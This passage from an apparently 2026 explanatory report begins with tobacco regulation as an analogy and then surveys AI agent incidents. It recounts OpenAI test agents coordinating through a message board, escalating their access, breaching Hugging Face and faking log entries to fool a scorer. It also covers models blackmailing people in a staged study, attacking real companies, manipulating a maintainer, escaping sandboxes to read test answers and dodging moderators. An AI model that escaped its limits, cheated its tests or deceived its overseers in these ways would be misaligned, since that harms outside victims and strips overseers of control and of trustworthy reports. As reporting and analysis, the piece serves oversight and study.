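| Nicotine | No power to remove it or to make cigarettes unappealing | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| Health warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Required large pictures on the front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned them unless the FDA approved a reduced-risk claim |
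| "Reduced-risk" products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Also required a benefit to the whole population |
| State advertising rules | Keep the federal law that blocked them | Let states regulate tobacco marketing, but not the product's design |

Philip Morris therefore lost on several points but still supported the bill. Most of the documents date from 2000 and 2001, so they don't fully explain why, but the rest of the law suggests one reason.

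The Act let cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 stay there without new approval, while the manufacturer of a new product generally had to show that selling it would protect public health. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, written for lawmakers shortly before the vote, said it was hard to imagine how a conventional cigarette could pass this test. A manufacturer could avoid the test by showing that its product was substantially equivalent to an existing one. The Act also banned most flavourings but spared menthol, whose brands made up more than a quarter of the market, and many people saw this as a concession to win Philip Morris's support.

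Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, together sold about 38 percent, and both opposed the bill. A company that can't advertise has trouble persuading smokers to leave a brand they already know. Landman (2009) reports the rivals' complaint that the restrictions would "freeze market share where it is". She also quotes a public health doctor, Joel Nitzkin, who called the bill a "big gift to Philip Morris" because it protected existing cigarettes while obstructing newer and possibly less harmful products.

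In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order and Philip Morris was at the top of it. They also feared that "FDA regulated" would sound like an endorsement and help the company in court. Leading health organisations, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, supported the bill because they thought they could win FDA authority over tobacco only by compromising with the industry.

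It is hard to say how much the law protected the company's lead. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* reports that Altria, the parent of Philip Morris in the United States, held more than half of the cigarette market in the years after the Act. Its share had been roughly the same beforehand, which fits the rivals' prediction, but brand loyalty might have produced the same result.

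The law didn't keep every substitute off the market. *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes* recounts that Juul came to lead the new e-cigarette market and that Altria bought 35 percent of the company.

Some of the public benefits also came late. The FDA planned to introduce the picture warnings in 2012, but delays and industry lawsuits held them up. A model in *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* suggests that starting on time might have prevented about a third more smoking deaths than starting a decade later. A rule that looks expensive for a company when it passes may cost much less in practice.

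The marketing limits that Philip Morris supported in 2009 probably hurt its competitors more than they hurt Philip Morris. An outside observer could easily have mistaken that support for a costly signal, because the company was accepting limits on its own marketing over its competitors' objections. Philip Morris had also understood that those objections were useful. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the effort would then look less favourable to tobacco.

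Rivals' complaints about a rule are therefore good evidence of whom it might burden, but not of why its backer supports it. Internal documents are much better evidence of motive, though outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a leak. To judge an AI company's motives, it would help to see what its staff wrote to one another before the company chose its public explanation.

Tobacco is a poor guide to AI in other respects. Philip Morris asked for regulation after decades of denial, heavy legal losses and a collapse in its reputation, whereas Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, when OpenAI was popular and faced no comparable lawsuits. Epidemiologists had also measured the harm cigarettes do to people who use them as intended, but nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way.

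An AI company would also gain less than a tobacco company from protecting its existing products. A cigarette brand can sell for decades, but a frontier developer has to replace its best model within months, and each replacement would need approval. The leading companies would bear that burden repeatedly, though they could afford it more easily than a start-up making its first application.

The politics also differ, because Philip Morris's largest competitors fought its bill, while the heads of the three leading AI companies want broadly similar rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all support independent testing of frontier models before release. So none of them is likely to be using such a rule to cripple the other two, though all three might still gain at the expense of smaller developers.

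## The intrusion at Hugging Face and who established the facts

In the best-documented case of 2026, the victim found the break-in before the company responsible did. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after its monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out real alarms, detected an intruder. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours, and the company thought it would normally take days. It found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets but had not tampered with the public models that other developers download. It also reported the attack to the police.

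Hugging Face could tell that software was running the attack, because the actions came so fast and from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but it did not know whose software it was. It wrongly suggested that someone had either broken the safeguards on a company's hosted model or used an open-weight model that had none. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still could not name a culprit, but explained that the case seemed new because agents had carried out the whole intrusion, whereas earlier attackers had used AI for single jobs such as writing phishing emails.

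OpenAI identified the agents as its own the next day. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the same day that his company strongly believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record, which reported the remark, said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

### What OpenAI had asked the models to do

The agents were taking the hacking test ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. To pass a task, an agent has to use the known vulnerability it is given to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail.

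To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its customers' agents also have standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, but these agents had neither. OpenAI let some of them work for days.

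Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. It accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", but a week later said it was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of them, nobody could reach the flag through the specified vulnerability. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents had days to spend on a task and a strong tendency not to give up, so when a task was impossible, they kept looking for another way to pass.

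### The signs OpenAI missed

The attack on Hugging Face followed two months of smaller breaches inside OpenAI. Almost everything known about the breaches comes from OpenAI, which described them at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and in more detail three weeks later.

On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking for a missing file it needed. Other agents with access to the store found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had used the store to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

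A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. When the agents overloaded the store a week later, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the store, then resumed testing on 7 July. Other staff had by then come across the message board twice, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response to the overload did not know about it or understand its significance.

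Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public, and the next day agents were running commands on the company's servers. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level control of some groups of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

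OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm went off about OpenAI's own network, where agents had been extending their access and now controlled a research cluster. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its records of the attack.

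Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, while OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were its own. In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That accurately describes the alarm of 19 July, but that alarm concerned OpenAI's network and came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

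Other companies' customers were affected too. OpenAI reported that the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the data in the remaining two. Agents also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI also found that its agents had entered a few more accounts during other tests.

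For the first two weeks, Hugging Face, the victim, explained more about the intrusion than OpenAI, the company responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, while executives at other AI companies were pressing for details. On 27 July Hugging Face released its full forensic timeline. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page timeline with the short update OpenAI published that week. Elastic, which sells software for detecting intrusions, called the route through Hugging Face's systems familiar.

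A third company, JFrog, corroborated part of OpenAI's account. JFrog makes the package store OpenAI was using, and Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the company had listed eight security flaws in the product and credited OpenAI with reporting them. The list confirms that the flaws existed, but not that agents used them to escape.

### Seven hundred agents and a message board

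METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. The 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

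The attack was much larger than most people had realised. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that number with the one or two agents people had assumed. Hugging Face was probably less surprised, since it had described a swarm from the start.

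METR also revised the explanation of why the agents did it. In July OpenAI had said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and stole the answers to get one. But Greenblatt (2026) explains, in a short summary under the same title, that the agents already had a better method. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task by working out what the flag would be, without hacking anything.

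Some of the agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. So instead of simply handing in the flags, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The evidence for that motive is good but not decisive. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most were interested in both. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. In its August summary, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack.

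OpenAI's version of ExploitGym accepted any correct flag, so the agents could have had a perfect score on the first night, and they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. David Spies explained the attack by saying that the models had to satisfy a second AI model that judged their methods. The agents had read about such a judge and were trying to satisfy it, but it did not exist.

The agents began cooperating on the evening of 8 July, when one that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed work on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to this coordinator.

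The agents developed rules as they went along, which let them put a "hold" on shared equipment or veto another agent's plan. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posed as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

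Some agents damaged their own chances to help the others. Agents that were nearly out of budget volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, and others pressured volunteers who hesitated. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's early description of models each pursuing one narrow goal, or with the Institute for Security and Technology's view that the agents had no goal beyond finishing their task. Still, the goal they shared was modest, since they were trying to help one another cheat on a test.

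Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had asked for. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). But METR found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. It searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

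The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, again to fool the scorer they had imagined. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, but all of these were small, obvious tests. It saw only rare and weak signs that agents aimed to hide from people.

The two reports of 26 August are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but METR found altered entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The monitors may use different logs, or OpenAI may have missed these cases. Outsiders need to know which explanation is right because OpenAI now plans to rely much more on monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions.

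### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security damage went, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI had handled the incident well. The remit also excluded whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else. Fortune (2026) noted this limited scope when the two reports came out.

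The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and its feedback led them to change some of the emphasis and tone. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

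METR wanted companies to keep inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and it acknowledged in a footnote that this had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on such invitations have a reason to soften their criticism, and METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence.

OpenAI did give more access than it had first offered. The original plan was a two-day visit, for which OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the agents' activity in the attack. In its drafts, METR pointed out the gap. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually provided transcripts covering more than 90 percent of the activity on the message board. METR discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some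 of their records.

The researchers also had to trust AI more than they would have liked. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That was too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it played down an agent's plainly deceptive description of malicious code. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

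At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and it might have gone further if the others hadn't stopped.

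### What the records can settle

How confident we can be depends on who held the evidence:

| Question | Main evidence | Check from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did an intruder break into Hugging Face? | Hugging Face's logs | The victim recorded it before OpenAI came forward |
| Was it OpenAI's agents? | OpenAI's transcripts and stored files | Hugging Face's records contained the same storage account and an OpenAI server name |
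| How many agents took part, and why? | Transcripts and messages | METR analysed them, but OpenAI supplied them |
| Why did the models behave this way? | OpenAI's review of its training | None |
| Why did OpenAI miss the early signs? | OpenAI's account | None |

Hugging Face's own records are strong evidence against a staged event. The company had published its findings and gone to the police before OpenAI said anything in public, so a hoax would have needed either Hugging Face's help or a real crime against it. The transcripts also match Hugging Face's account in small details. For example, they show agents puzzling over passwords that had stopped working when Hugging Face says it cut them off. METR's report adds less on this point because its data came from OpenAI.

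Dividing the blame between the models' behaviour and OpenAI's engineering is much harder. OpenAI set impossible tasks, let supposedly separate agents share a piece of software, and resumed testing without understanding the message board. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, ordinary precautions could have stopped the attack, which supports Klonick's view that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly.

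Yet over 90 percent of the agents that were active on the message board when the attack took off joined in, even though many had recognised that it was out of bounds. That behaviour came from the models themselves, and partly from how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score. When a model behaves badly because its training rewarded it for doing so, that is also an engineering failure, but a better sandbox would not fix it.

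OpenAI later ran an experiment that comes closest to separating the two causes. It gave agents ExploitGym tasks again, but with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its public products. Under these conditions, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. If it holds, much of the behaviour depended on the instructions and software the agents were given.

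A hundredfold drop might still not be enough. If it applied evenly, it would reduce 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents would be less likely to find a way in, but a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords, and a single agent was the first to run commands on the company's servers. The rest mostly built on what those few had discovered.

Buck Shlegeris's suspicion that some of the models had received no alignment training has also been neither confirmed nor ruled out. METR understood that the research model was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. But OpenAI, citing intellectual property, removed some details of how it had trained and used the model, so outsiders cannot judge how much alignment training the model had received.

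Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI called for regulation when it disclosed the incident in July. Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese open-weight model for its own investigation, and it advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI encouraged security teams to apply for access to its most capable hacking models. Each company's advice suited its own business.

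## The other incidents and how far outsiders have confirmed them

Before 2026, most of the public evidence that agents might act against the people they work for came from staged experiments. The best known is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, a month after it first reported blackmail in a safety test. The paper tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model handled email for an invented company and had a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair, but nobody told it to use the affair.

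Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96 percent of test runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's claim that the blackmail attempts came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, and its statement that it knew of no such case in real use.

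Critics objected that the scenario invited the result. The researchers had presented the threat and the means of blackmail together, and they acknowledged that they had left the models little choice but to fail or cause harm. A model trained on many thrillers could recognise the plot and continue it as expected. The 96 percent rate therefore applies only to this scenario and is not an estimate of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

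In the study's one check on this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if the model had only been doing what it thought the test called for. The check assumes that a model's statements about its beliefs are a good guide to its behaviour, an assumption Anthropic had to back away from in 2026.

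Anthropic later gave the critics some support. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has eliminated the behaviour from newer models. Anthropic thus comes close to saying that the model was following a familiar story. But a model that did this with access to a real email account could still cause serious harm.

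In summer 2026 Anthropic ran new simulations on models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. This time it distinguished models that carry out a user's harmful request from models that pursue a motive of their own, since only the second kind misbehave against instructions. Anthropic described the work as actively looking for failures under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, so the better answer to the critics has to come from unscripted events.

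### What happened outside the laboratory

Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, these are the main cases that companies, governments and volunteers made public in 2026:

| Case | Date | Task | Harm | Who found or announced it | Evidence from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four intrusions by Claude models | From January; disclosed 30 July and 9 September | Hacking exercises meant to be offline | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious code run on 15 systems | Anthropic, searching its test records | Limited; METR agreed to investigate |
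| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July; disclosed 4 August | Hacking exercises with internet access | Attempts to deceive and attack real targets, all unsuccessful | The institute's security team | The institute is a government body |
| Meta's model | Disclosed in early August | A test | One outside company breached | Meta | The confirmation is Meta's own |
| Google's Gemini | Reported in September | A test | Three companies' systems entered | Google confirmed it | The confirmation is Google's own |
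| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Announced 5 August | A hacking test | None reported | Frontier Security, which ran the test | The tester is not the developer |
| German wiki | 24 May–2 July; disclosed 4 September | A timed test | More than 15,000 edits to someone else's site | Volunteer researchers | Edits and traffic on the site itself |
| False murder tip | 18 July; disclosed 9 October | Trying out tasks on random web pages | One invented tip to the police | Anthropic | Philadelphia police confirmed it |

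### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was taking hacking exercises built by an outside contractor, Irregular. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

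In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It did this in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

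These incidents came to light through Anthropic's disclosure, not a victim's complaint. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the package but had not traced it to Anthropic. The public would probably not have heard of these cases otherwise, so it is hard to argue that the company was inflating events others already knew about.

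However, Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was favorable to the model. The company called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It also drew "cautious optimism" from the fact that its newest model had stopped on its own.

Anthropic withdrew much of that in its assessment of 9 September. Its staff had tested the July explanation by resampling, which means restarting a model partway through the original record with different evidence and checking whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the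 history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company also admitted that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. The research model's decision to stop looked less reassuring after the re-runs, because that model kept attacking in most of them. But Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

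Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in an invented scenario while it was attacking real companies. This complicates the critics' argument that models misbehave in staged experiments because they can tell the scenarios are invented. A model's belief that it is being tested doesn't protect anyone if the belief is wrong, or if the model adopts it because it is convenient.

The September assessment also made the harm look worse. It mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account did not. It also discloses a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search had missed this incident, and the company found the records in August while assembling files for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to read the 9.2 million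 that an initial filter had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic released the record of the PyPI attack, so other researchers can examine its interpretation of that case. It also signed an agreement giving METR access to further records and to employees, initially for eight weeks. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. But Anthropic produced the September findings itself, including the experiments in which newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warned that these results might not carry over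 to the real world.

The assessment also cites the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as a reason to slow frontier development, a policy Anthropic was promoting that month. Readers who suspect regulatory capture can fairly point to that. But the assessment's main finding was that one of Anthropic's own products had behaved worse than Anthropic said in July.

### Deception in a British government test

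Some of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), not from a company. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine hacking test. The institute had left some safety filters off and given the agents internet access to see what a real attacker might achieve with them. It had not asked the agents to attack anyone outside the exercise.

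Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's finding that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

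The worst case involved a volunteer who maintained an open-source project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities, and used them to press the volunteer to approve malicious code. When the volunteer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. The volunteer rejected the code.

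This is closer to the blackmail study than anything else that happened in 2026, since an agent manipulated a person, and the person was real rather than scripted by researchers. The agent did this to complete its assigned exercise, though, not to avoid being switched off. The test was also unusual because the agents had been assigned to hack with some of their safeguards removed.

The case is strong confirmation. The institute sells no models, the maintainer was a real witness, and both developers acknowledged their models' part. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. The institute had its own embarrassment to manage because it had exposed the public to the agents. Scientific American reports that the British government did not make staff available for comment.

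Mythos 5 also had the worst results in Anthropic's replication tests, which used different exercises. This suggests a real difference between models, but we can't tell how large it is from the counts of 17 and two actions without knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had.

### One contractor, several incidents

OpenAI confirmed its role in the British case and disclosed another, in which its models reached the internet during supposedly offline exercises run by Irregular. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by a single contractor. The cases involve two developers and several models, but they are not independent accidents. Some probably happened because of how one supplier set up its tests, and fixing that supplier's procedures might have prevented several of them.

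That is good evidence for the security engineers' explanation of the year's events. The explanation doesn't account for everything, because one model stopped once it was online, while another with the same open connection published malicious code.

Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents, but little detail is available. DHInsights reports that Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. In September Google confirmed a similar problem, which The Indian Express covered under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. These cases matter mainly because Meta, which supports open models, had no obvious reason to support Anthropic's argument. Because the main evidence is the companies' own confirmations, we can't learn much from these cases about why the models did it.

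### Kimi K3 and the missing lock

A milder case involved a Chinese open-weight model, which did not hack anyone. Frontier Security, an American security firm, announced on 5 August that the model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had left its test environment, according to RANE (2026). The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the model got online, downloaded the test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, and read the solution instead of working it out.

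Nobody seems to dispute that this happened, but the parties disagree about who was at fault. The test ran on sandbox software from the UK AI Security Institute. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the institute blamed how Frontier Security had configured the software. Each explanation suits the organisation that gave it, but both can be right, as with the attack on Hugging Face.

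Kimi K3 looked up the answers to a test, a milder form of what OpenAI's closed models had tried to do in July. These cases suggest that both open and closed models tend to cheat, but not that open models are more prone to it.

### The German wiki

Outsiders, not OpenAI, announced the wiki case two months after it ended. Reuters reported in early September that a group including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had been searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. In late August they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit.

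The agents were taking a timed test and used the site to trade answers. In Willison's timeline, agents started posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. The agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs, then resumed for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

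The researchers could link the agents to OpenAI without its help. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service and visits from internet addresses associated with the company. It also mentions posts about bypassing the sandbox and about preserving information in case an agent was terminated. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the incident had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in the report on that attack, and that the company had acted in good faith.

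Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, told Reuters that he had counted 18 further sites that agents used between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding new ones within hours of the first report. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, six groups of investigators had found such sites, and the agents' activity on them breached restrictions but was not hacking.

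The damage was small. A moderator had to clean up after a swarm of software agents, and some test results became worthless. The case matters more for how people learned of it. Outsiders found the evidence on a public website that OpenAI did not control, and there was more of it than the first report suggested. It revealed a whole episode that OpenAI had not mentioned. If companies were exaggerating how often their agents misbehave, an outside search should have found less than they had admitted. Why OpenAI did not mention the episode is a separate question, but Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI rules, asked whether the silence proved that disclosure had to be mandatory.

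### A false murder tip, and agents at work

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, most of them unrelated to hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some involved American government websites. Anthropic judged them much less severe than the earlier intrusions and did not name the organisations.

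One of them soon identified itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved killing. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms.

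Philadelphia police confirmed receiving the tip, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It was dated 18 July and had gone to spam, so no detective followed it up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says officials criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. The police could therefore verify the event independently, but they had not recognised the tip as an AI agent's work when it arrived. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

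Even this was an automated test. The clearest example from ordinary use came in April, when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the whole working database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, along with its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours, and paying customers lost access to the service. No one had asked the agent to attack anything or removed its safeguards for an experiment.

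Other cases from daily work were less dramatic. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. In another case, an OpenAI agent trying to get another team's work split a secret access key into pieces to get past security controls, then published it on GitHub.

These incidents are less dramatic than a swarm of agents breaking into Hugging Face, but an agent can evidently delete a customer's data or leak a key while doing a normal job, and most businesses are more likely to suffer those losses. A common objection to the other incidents is that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic believes this about its four intrusions, because in ordinary use nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its products have extra filters. That may well be right about attacks on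 third parties.

### Why the databases can't give a rate

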